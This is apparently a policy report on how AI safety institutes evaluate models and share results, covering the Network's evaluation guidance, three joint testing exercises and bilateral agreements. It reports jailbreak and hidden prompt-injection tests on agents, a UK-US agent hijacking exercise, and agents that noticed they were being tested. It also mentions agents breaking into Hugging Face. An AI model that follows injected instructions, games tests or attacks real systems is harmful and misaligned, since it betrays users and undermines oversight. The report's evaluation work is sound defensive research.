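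4. Draw out the model's full ability, a process that evaluators call capability elicitation. The evaluator should use one set of questions to improve the prompts and settings, and a separate set to produce the final score.
5. Run the evaluation. The evaluator should begin with a small part of the test, confirm that everything works and only then pay for the full run.
6. Debug it. The evaluator should read records of what the model did, especially where it failed or produced an odd result, because an average score can hide a fault in the test.

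The rule about separate questions prevents what the Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever prompt the evaluator uses. Chance alone will typically move its score by about 5 percentage points. If the evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score will average about 59%, assuming the scores vary independently. The winning prompt would score only about 50% on new questions.

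*Best Practice* recommends setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. Keeping the final questions separate avoids an inflated score but makes the score less precise. If a test has 200 questions and the evaluator reserves 50 for the final score, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is about 14 points either way, compared with 7 if all 200 had counted. The Network acknowledges that its recommended percentages are a rule of thumb, and that someone with a very large test can use a smaller share for tuning.

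Judge models make large tests affordable, but two institutes that use different judges may grade identical answers differently, a problem that affects much of the exchange between institutes. In its advice on scoring, the Network therefore asks evaluators to check a representative sample of a judge's grades against human grades. It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score and away from those they care about.

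Several of the debugging rules deal with results that look better or worse than they should. A model may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment, so evaluators should cut off internet access unless the task needs it. The company that hosts a model may run it in a degraded form, which evaluators can often detect by comparing early results with published scores. Evaluators should also report any output in which a model mentions that it recognises a test, though a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

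These rules would make it much easier for one institute to use another's results. However, a small team may not have the resources for repeated trials, human checks on the judge and a full set of records. The Network twice leaves open what such a team should do first. The French advice to start from the decision helps here, because an evaluator who only needs to know whether a model is worth a closer look can accept a rougher answer.

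### What the guidance leaves out

The Network placed several kinds of evaluation outside the scope of the document:

- tests of AI agents;
- safeguard tests, including red-teaming;
- human uplift studies;
- propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- assessments of specialised professional abilities that need expert judgement; and
- open-world evaluations, a field that is still emerging.

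The document also contains no advice on building new tests or interpreting the results of existing ones, so a ministry that follows it can obtain a sound score without knowing whether that score is cause for concern.

These gaps include most of what governments need to know about severe risks. Governments need uplift studies to find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and evidence about safeguards to find out whether criminals could switch off its refusals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were able to do so, but investigators also had to ask why they did, which a test of ability alone would not have predicted.

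*Best Practice*'s most serious omission is agents, although it points out that many of its rules apply to them too. In Britain's Zero Energy test, for example, AISI disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, as the guidance requires. Keeping full records and doing small trial runs would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the work. But the setup error that gave the models extra starting access was a fault in the simulated network, and the Network left the design of test environments for agents to other guides. That design determines whether an agent test is safe as well as whether its result is valid. A model in a badly isolated multiple-choice test might look up an answer, but a badly isolated agent can attack a real company.

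The Network had reasons to start with something easier than agent testing. New evaluators are likely to run automated tests first, and someone who cannot yet keep proper records of a question-and-answer test is not ready to supervise an agent for several hours. Good guidance on agents also exists elsewhere, and the document refers readers to the American draft, a protocol by the private evaluator METR and two academic papers. But institutes that follow different guides may produce results that nobody can compare, and the Network exists to solve that problem. Its members had also tested agents together a year earlier, so they had their own experience to write up.

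### What comes next

After the Seoul meeting, the members said they would agree on further best practices, with particular attention to what agents can do, but gave no date. The July document was published about seven months after the San Diego discussions. If guidance on agents took as long from Seoul, it would appear around February 2027. It could easily take longer, because the members would have to agree on how to isolate an agent, which tools to give it, how much computing power to allow and how to judge a partly completed task.

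The members could first publish a short text on isolating agents and checking the test environment, since mistakes there can harm people who are not involved in the test. They could add advice on comparing agents' scores later, when they have had more practice running the same agent tests in different countries.

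## What did the three joint testing exercises find?

The Network's members have tested models together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so a government can learn almost nothing from their scores about a model released in late 2026. The members' main aim was to improve their methods. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the focus of the third exercise as better testing, not ranking models. The exercises still matter because the institutes recorded how their tests went wrong and found several of the faults only by comparing results.

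| Exercise | Models | What the members tested | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages | Three institutes, three public tests |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking ability | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; about 130,000 cyber samples |
| Third, July 2025 | Four models, all anonymous, plus two as judges | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information; hacking ability | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking exercises |

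### The pilot: three institutes, one model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model (LLM) whose weights Meta had published. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called the pilot a proof of concept. Its members wanted to learn what happens when several teams run the same test, so they accepted that at least two of the three tests were probably too easy for the model.

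The first test was a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test.

The institutes could not have explained the gap from the scores alone. They exchanged their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to two technical choices. One was the limit on the length of the model's answers. A model that reasons step by step writes a lot before it reaches a result, and if the limit cuts it off, the scoring program finds no answer and marks the question wrong. The other was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A program that expects "1200" might reject "$1,200". Both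 faults are easy to spot in the logs, where a reader can see a calculation that stops halfway or a correct number that the program missed.

After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the way the institute ran the test. An institute working alone might have noticed the problem by comparing its score with the developer's, but it can't do that if nobody has run the test before, as is often the case when a government builds its own test of a dangerous ability.

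Scores varied more on the reading test, and this time there was no fault to correct. The model had to answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage did not contain the answer. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and no examples. The American team also gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test, and the model scored 82.7.

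The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall *R* (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the correct answer is two words long and the model includes them in an eight-word sentence. Then *P* = 0.25, *R* = 1 and F1 = 0.4. An instruction to use as few words as possible could raise the same model's F1 to 1 without improving its understanding of the passage. The institutes did not report how much of their gap came from wordiness.

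All three reading scores are legitimate and suit different decisions. A security ministry would want the American figure, because a determined attacker will also refine the instructions. A health ministry that expects staff to type simple questions may learn more from the British one. The participants concluded that institutes should report how a model performs across several prompting strategies. They also discussed registering methods before a test, so that nobody chooses a favourable method after seeing the results.

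Only the American team ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given all the worked examples in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. Members suggested involving native speakers next time, and the second exercise did so on a much larger scale.

### Safeguards in ten languages

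Singapore's institute led a test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, to find out how well safeguards work outside English. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* but do not say which model received which score.

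The English set had 699 prompts. In 251 of them, the user tried to override the model's instructions, a technique called jailbreaking. Another 148 concerned private information, and there were 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. Members translated the prompts, though only part of the set for some languages. Human graders then decided whether each reply was acceptable, meaning both relevant and safe.

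On average, graders accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, though every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. The gap appeared in languages with plenty of training data, such as Mandarin and Japanese, as well as in those with little.

These averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. The models were best at refusing to help with intellectual property violations and worst at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with a gap between English and the best language of about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A government therefore can't assume that a model is safest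 in English and less safe by a fixed amount in its own language.

Graders also needed to know how speakers of each language refuse requests. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which speakers would consider impolite. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese replies, found that the models sometimes refused by offering detailed, harmless alternatives. Someone who searched the replies only for explicit refusals would miss many of these indirect ones.

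Translation also caused problems. The software the Canadians used for a first draft often produced Mandarin when they wanted Cantonese. They had intended the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies as Hong Kong immigrants in Canada might, and some requests meant as misuse no longer counted as misuse in that setting. In Telugu, one model answered a question about a man's family with a confused passage about the film industry, partly in English. Graders could hardly call such a reply safe or unsafe, so the institutes added a "not applicable" label.

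### AI agents that failed most of their tasks

The third exercise tested agents, which can do damage by acting as well as by giving bad advice. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how members gave two agents simulated tools, such as email and file systems, and set them 156 tasks in English and each of eight other languages. Model A was a large closed model and Model B a smaller open one. The tasks were of three kinds:

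- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- An ordinary user makes a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passes if it does not follow the instruction. It fails if it refuses the user's own request.
- An ordinary user makes a request with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it finishes the job safely or asks for clarification.

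Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those in the second exercise. However, the models, languages and subjects had all changed, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

A failure did not always mean that the agent had done harm. An agent also failed on a harmless request if it could not operate its tools, and roughly 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in an execution failure. Model A's failure in 54% of its tasks therefore does not mean that it behaved dangerously in all of them.

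An agent could also pass because it was incompetent. The Canadian institute found that both agents resisted attackers' hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. But in Farsi the agents also failed much more often when operating their tools, and were more likely to leave a harmful task half finished once they began it. The institute concluded that the agents were less able to follow the attackers' instructions, not more cautious, and predicted that models would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. A single pass rate doesn't show whether an agent was cautious or incapable, so institutes need to record ability and safety separately.

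The simulation was not always convincing either. In English, Model A showed signs of detecting it at least twice and Model B at least five times. In one case, an agent submitted an official application under a fake identity, as asked, while describing the task as an exercise with a fictional character. Some agents treated an attacker's instruction as ordinary text and copied it. They passed those tasks, but an institute could not assume they would pass if the attack were better disguised.

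### What 156 tasks can and cannot establish

If the 156 tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error for Model A's mean pass rate is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way. An institute that drew a different set of 156 tasks could easily have obtained any score from 38% to 54%.

The margin is wider when comparing two languages, because both scores are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the difference must exceed about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points, which is too small to show that it was safer in English. The two agents' combined pass rate was only about 3 points higher in English than in Hindi, which is much too small a difference to interpret. Institutes could detect smaller differences by comparing results task by task,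 since the tasks were translations of one another. But the overall scores alone don't give a minister enough evidence to rank languages with similar scores.

Comparisons within a category are weaker still, because fraud and leaks of sensitive information each accounted for only about half the tasks. Model B did 8 points better on leaks in Farsi than in English, which could easily be chance. The Canadian explanation of the Farsi results therefore depends more on the failed tool calls that graders saw in the transcripts than on the scores.

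The exercise does support some conclusions. Model A led Model B in all nine languages, by an average of 23 points, which is more than twice the margin. The gap between Model A's best and worst languages, 57% and 33%, is also larger than chance would normally produce between the highest and lowest of nine scores.

The margin covers only luck in the choice of tasks, not translation errors, disagreements between graders or the variation that would appear if an institute reran the same task. For comparison, a score of 85% on all 699 prompts of the second exercise has a sampling margin of less than 3 points, but adding more prompts would not fix the badly translated ones.

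### How far judge models can replace people

In both multilingual exercises, the members checked their judge models against human graders. In the second, the judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on at most 5%.

Most often, a model gave a warning and then supplied the harmful material anyway. One user claimed to have a lock of hair from a named man, gave the man's address and asked about using the hair for a DNA test. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

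Low disagreement rates can overstate the judge's accuracy. Disagreement over Cantonese was below 5%, but the Canadians did not test jailbreaking prompts in Cantonese, and those prompts caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages where they were tested. A judge can also look accurate simply because most replies are acceptable. Averaged over the two models, graders accepted about 79% of replies, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them only about 21% of the time. If the Japanese replies were typical, the actual judge did little better, disagreeing 18.9% of the time.

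Agents were harder to grade. Model C, a large closed judge, disagreed with the human graders 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language. Model D, a smaller open judge whose developer listed only English as a supported language, disagreed 23% to 41% of the time. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have disagreed with the humans roughly 35% of the time, because the two agents passed about 35% of tasks on average. Model C's average disagreement was about a third lower than that, and Model D's was about a fifth lower.

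The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were too lenient in most languages, and Mandarin was the only one in which both were stricter than the humans. Both misclassified a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as harmless. Some judges passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then paused to ask for details, while the humans failed it because it had started.

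Lenient judge models can change a result substantially. Suppose human graders pass 46 of 100 runs and a judge model disagrees with them on 24, wrongly passing 16 and wrongly failing 8. The measured pass rate would be 54%. The Canadians found a split close to this two-to-one ratio when Model C judged leaks in Farsi. The 8-point error is as large as the sampling margin, and testing more tasks would not reduce it.

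Human graders were an imperfect standard. They disagreed about whether an agent should remove a patient's identity before sending personal data to a doctor, and some were quicker than others to call a case impossible to judge. Participants in the second exercise warned that seeing the judge's verdicts could influence graders, so the organisers kept them off the graders' main sheet in the third. Some of the agreement between graders and the judge in the second exercise may therefore have come from graders accepting the judge's verdicts.

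Researchers at Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's digital development agency have since tested six LLM judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*). They checked whether each judge gave the same verdict when a reply was translated or rephrased without changing its meaning. The researchers had no correct verdicts to compare with, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy. The judges were fairly consistent on violent content but less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges also disagreed with one another. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, while the others generally did not.

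Vishnubhotla and colleagues also show that simple percentages can mislead. When one judge, Command A, assessed the safety of the same advice in six languages, its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but it gave nearly every reply the same verdict. Corrected for chance, its agreement was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The Network's exercises reported simple disagreement rates. Also reporting a corrected measure would have made the languages easier to compare.

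A majority vote of several judges would not help where they all overlook harmful content that follows a warning. In its July 2026 guidance, the Network asks evaluators to check a sample of grades by hand. The results in Telugu and Kiswahili suggest that they should draw a separate sample for each language.

### When a hacking test is broken

The second and third exercises also tested hacking ability. In the second, Britain ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 practice exercises in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) contains no scores from this work. In the pilot, the institutes had reconciled their methods after running the tests. This time they agreed on prompts beforehand and examined the results with one tool,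 Inspect. They found that this made the review quicker, but did not publish how many hours it saved.

In the third exercise, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on public hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of tasks affected success more than any setting did. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made little difference overall, partly because the models found simple ways round a missing tool. Doubling the computing allowed for each attempt added almost no successes, although a more capable model might have made better use of it. Repeating each task reduced the uncertainty, but going beyond about five attempts helped little.

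One setting controls how random a model's choices are, and raising it reduced one model's success but hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E in their detailed analysis but mistakenly name Model F in their closing list of findings, and UK AISI repeated the mistake in its summary. This does little harm because both models are anonymous, and the advice to try out settings on a few tasks first is sound either way.

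The most useful finding was about technical problems in the test environments. Members searched the records of failed attempts at one set of exercises and found signs of such problems, such as missing files or a lost connection, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The problems did not necessarily cause all of those failures, because a better model might have worked around them. In one exercise, however, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

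A government that sees only the low score could conclude that a model is bad at hacking, even though part of the test was impossible. The setup error in Britain's Zero Energy test had the opposite effect. Institutes can catch both kinds of error by checking that each task can be solved as intended before they count the results.

### Which lessons the institutes applied

The members learned from one exercise to the next. After the pilot, they agreed on prompts earlier. After the second exercise, they added another judge and asked graders to record whether an agent's output was coherent as well as whether it was safe. But they did not apply every lesson. Vij and colleagues recommended running each multilingual test several times, yet in the fraud and leaks part of the third exercise, members again reported results from one run per language and model. The hacking part was much better, with ten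 attempts per task.

Singapore and South Korea tried to correct other weaknesses in their own follow-up. They dropped the attackers and gave agents routine office work, such as handling refunds or preparing for a new employee's arrival. They replaced obviously artificial data, such as the address bob@example.com, with more realistic details. They also gave the judge narrower questions, such as whether an email disclosed an API key (a code that gives a program access to a service) rather than whether it disclosed any sensitive information.

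Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) covers the first round, in which each institute built its own test environment for the same 11 scenarios. The best agent in Singapore's runs completed 39% of attempts correctly and without mishandling data, but only 8% in South Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in how they had set up the agents and the exercise. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the judge on 6% to 7% of verdicts about correctness and 18% of those about safety. Narrow questions may have helped, but safety was still harder to judge than correctness.

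The institutes refined the scenarios and ran 12 of them in a second round. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that both teams used the same agents, judge model and scoring criteria. On the six scenarios that Singapore had designed, one agent was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of South Korea's. Another agent's rates were closer, at 17% and 15%. On the South Korean scenarios, the two institutes found different agents to be correct most often.

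Both institutes found that the same agent was the safest on each set of scenarios. A government can rely on this finding more than on either institute's percentages, because it held in two separately built environments.

### What a single institute would have missed

Joint work made the clearest difference in the pilot. Singapore's score of 89.9% was plausible, so the institute had little reason to check its code for faults until it saw the American and British results. In the follow-up with South Korea, each institute could likewise have published a precise-looking figure without knowing that its partner would get a very different one using the same scenarios and models.

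The language work is a less clear-cut case, because a rich institute could have hired translators and graders, though it would also have needed people who knew which details to change. For the Hindi version of the agent tasks, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service familiar to Kenyans, with Airtel Money. It also replaced some references to international bank account numbers with UPI, India's payment system. Institutes that already employed speakers of Farsi or Kiswahili could notice faults that someone checking the English originals would have missed. The members also obtained human grading in ten languages without any one institute having to recruit all the graders.

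Britain could have learned most of the hacking strand's lessons alone, because the work needed only two open models, public exercises and people willing to read many transcripts. Its partners did some of the reading and varied more settings, but the findings about the computing budget and the missing files did not require several countries.

### What the exercises left out

The Network has not published a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues counted three in November 2026, and the AI Security Institute's account of the July meeting in Seoul does not mention a new one. The Network published the three exercises within eight months of one another, and almost 17 months have passed since the third.

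Agents have since become far more capable. An institute could rerun the 2025 tasks on a current model, for example to check the Canadian prediction about Farsi. But members took most of those tasks from public collections, so the institute would need new ones to rule out contamination.

None of the exercises involved an unreleased model. That made cooperation much easier, because the institutes could exchange complete logs of Llama's answers without revealing anything Meta wanted to keep secret. A developer's confidentiality terms for an unreleased model might prevent the kind of exchange the institutes used to explain the 89.9% score. The members have not yet shown publicly that they can trace a discrepancy under those conditions.

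The exercises also did not cover the most severe risks. None measured whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether an agent would try to escape human control. The hacking tests came closest, but they used practice tasks much simpler than an attack on a defended company. Members could openly publish prompts about piracy and phishing, but circulating the tasks and transcripts of a weapons test would be dangerous even among the ten members. Singapore and South Korea's follow-up did not cover these risks either, because it was about careless handling of data in everyday office work.

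## What do governments tell each other in pairs, as allies and as rivals?

The Network's joint exercises involved only models that had already been released. Evidence about unreleased models is more sensitive, and governments that share it usually do so in pairs. Britain and the United States were the first to show publicly that two state institutes could test a model together before its release.

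### Britain and the United States

The UK and US governments signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after both had announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park. They planned to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and consider exchanging staff.

The institutes soon went further than the memorandum required. In November 2024 they published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December one of OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, on subjects such as hacking and biology, and they reported the results together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this joint testing as its example of collaboration, where parties pursue a goal jointly, as distinct from coordination,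 where they agree on a goal and pursue it separately.

The work was much easier because both institutes already had their own arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither needed a company's permission to show its partner a model the partner had never seen. Few other pairs of governments both have such arrangements.

In January 2025, NIST described an exercise in which British and American red-teamers tried to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%, so testing only with known attacks would have badly underestimated the danger. Later that year, both countries' institutes examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The American centre looked for ways to take over the product, while the British institute tried to get round its safeguards against biological misuse. This avoided duplicated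 work, but it doesn't show how much the two told each other.

In September 2025 the American and British governments signed a wider technology agreement that included staff exchanges between their institutes and joint work on measurement, standards and advanced models. American officials suspended it that December in a trade dispute. The two institutes had worked as equals in the joint evaluations of 2024, but the White House's short-lived request to developers in September 2026 would have put the British institute behind the American one for early access. Even the closest partners can lose early access for reasons unrelated to the quality of their testing.

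### Britain and Canada

Canada had no AI safety institute when it and Britain announced a partnership in May 2024. Under the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the two countries would arrange secondments and share computing power. The British institute would also give its Canadian counterpart part of its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public supercomputing programme, for their joint research. The two countries also intended to work with the American institute on "systemic AI safety", meaning the protection of social systems where AI is used.

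Canada created its institute in November 2024, with $50 million over five years. In July 2025 it signed a $1 million partnership with the British institute to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists the partnership among the institute's international achievements. The $1 million is a tenth of the Canadian institute's average annual budget, a serious commitment for a small body. But it pays for research that outside scientists would probably publish anyway, so it is not evidence that the two institutes exchange confidential results.

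The October 2026 renewal deals with confidential material more directly. In it, Britain and Canada promise better arrangements for sharing information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades. They already have secure networks, common rules for classified documents and officials with the clearance to read them, so Britain and Canada don't have to build these for AI. In June 2026, the five countries' cyber agencies jointly called on organisations to act on the cyber risks from AI.

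The Cabinet Office text also provides for regular exchanges on frontier AI. This matters because officials who talk only when something has gone wrong may not know what their partner needs. The governments also want standards compatible enough for each country to recognise good security practice in the other, which could eventually save developers from proving the same thing to both governments.

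Some of the wording is weaker than in 2024, when the countries said they would put measures in place for secondments. In the new statement, two and a half years after the partnership began, they say they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and they don't mention shared computing. The drafters may have left out arrangements that already worked, or ministers may have become more cautious about promising them.

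Canada also has more to offer than it did in 2024. It has signed a memorandum on safety research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer. If the agreement gives the Canadian institute evidence about Cohere's models that Britain lacks, the exchange will become more equal.

### Why sensitive results travel in pairs

A government can choose which partner to trust with a secret, but if it shares the secret with a group, the secret is only as safe as the least secure member keeps it.

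Suppose an institute has a report on a dangerous weakness in an unreleased model. Each partner that reads it will send back comments or further tests worth 3 units to the institute. A leak would do 200 units of harm. Two partners use the same secure channels as the institute, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the report. Seven others each have a 2% chance.

If the institute shares only with the two secure partners, it gains 6 units. The chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%, so the expected cost is about 2 units. Sharing is clearly worthwhile. If it shares with all nine, it gains 27 units, but the chance of a leak rises to

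1 − 0.995² × 0.98⁷ ≈ 14%,

and the expected cost to about 28 units. The institute would do slightly better to share with nobody than with everybody.

A second advantage of small circles, which the example leaves out, is that leaks are easier to trace. If a government shares a document with only one partner and it appears in a newspaper, the government has a good idea who leaked it. The partner knows this, so it takes more care than it would as one of nine recipients who could each plausibly blame the others.

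Intelligence services also follow the third-party rule, under which a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the government that supplied it. If Britain told Canada about a weakness in an American model on these terms, Canada could not tell Japan without Britain's consent, even though Japan belongs to the Network. The rule makes governments more willing to share, but it also limits how far the evidence spreads.

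Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to both the Five Eyes and the Network. The Network's other six members (France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU) are outside the intelligence alliance and would have to get similar material some other way. Ten members could in theory form 45 pairs, each with its own agreement, contacts and security arrangements. A small institute can't maintain nine such relationships, and it may have little to offer in return for a second or third. Exchange in pairs therefore works best for governments that already have evidence and allies.

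A reasonable compromise would be to share the warning more widely than the evidence. Two allies could examine the sensitive material together, then send the rest of the Network a short statement of the danger, how confident they are in that assessment, and what defenders should do. The other members would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence, but they would at least know about the danger.

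### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China talk about AI as rivals. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the subject did not come up at their presidential summits until 2023. The two governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under President Trump. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But Lim and Kok write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the leaders had discussed the idea without formalising it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met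 Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

President Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and both governments published lists of what the leaders had agreed. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list appears in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are almost identical. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel between them for incidents.

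| Subject | In writing | Only said or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both lists. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese | A Chinese commentary reported that it would take place in Shenzhen |
| Incident channel | Both lists say the countries agreed to establish one | Bessent: the United States had proposed notification of threats to national security |
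| What counts as an incident | Neither list | No official definition |
| What to call the technology | The White House wrote that both leaders had chosen "super intelligence"; the Chinese list calls it AI throughout | |
| Military crises | The Chinese list: the armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible | |
| Human control of military AI | The AI passages of the September lists don't mention it | Bessent: the leaders agreed on it in November |

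The missing definition is the most serious gap. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, identifies the underlying dispute as who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. It says China wants reciprocal rules and does not want one side to set the threshold alone. That concern is reasonable, because if each government decides for itself, each can stay silent about its own accidents while complaining about the other's silence.

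The difference over names could cause trouble in a technical text. A rule about "SI incidents" might cover a misbehaving customer-service program or almost nothing, depending on which meaning of "super intelligence" a translator had in mind. Officials can avoid this by describing the systems they mean.

The White House has also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology policy director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Nothing in either list amounts to global governance. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the September agreement is coordination at most.

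### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump publicly warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi publicly called for it to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described two different rules. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's defensive system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first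 rule but probably not the second.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. An officer would learn little from Bessent's interview about whether a particular weapon complied. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was clearer because it was much narrower.

The Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne, doesn't mention a session of the new AI dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. The September agreement included a promise that specialists would hold an exchange in the same month as the Shenzhen summit, so the presidents' meeting there doesn't fulfil it on its own.

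### Who speaks for China on AI safety

China has no close equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, but foreign institutes that want to work with the country have several bodies to approach. Chinese experts introduced one of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as the country's counterpart to other national institutes in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreign scientists can therefore reach some of China's best researchers through it, but it is harder for them to know who could promise that a joint test would go ahead or that its results would stay confidential.

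The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, works more closely with companies. It published voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in the first round. Bucknall and colleagues compare these with the commitments that mostly Western developers made in Seoul. Neither set is binding, but together they give officials specific promises to compare.

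In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents it as a way to spread the benefits of AI and give developing countries more say in the rules. Such a broad body might do useful work on training and published methods, but it would be a poor place to exchange secrets, for the same reasons that sensitive results aren't shared with the whole Network.

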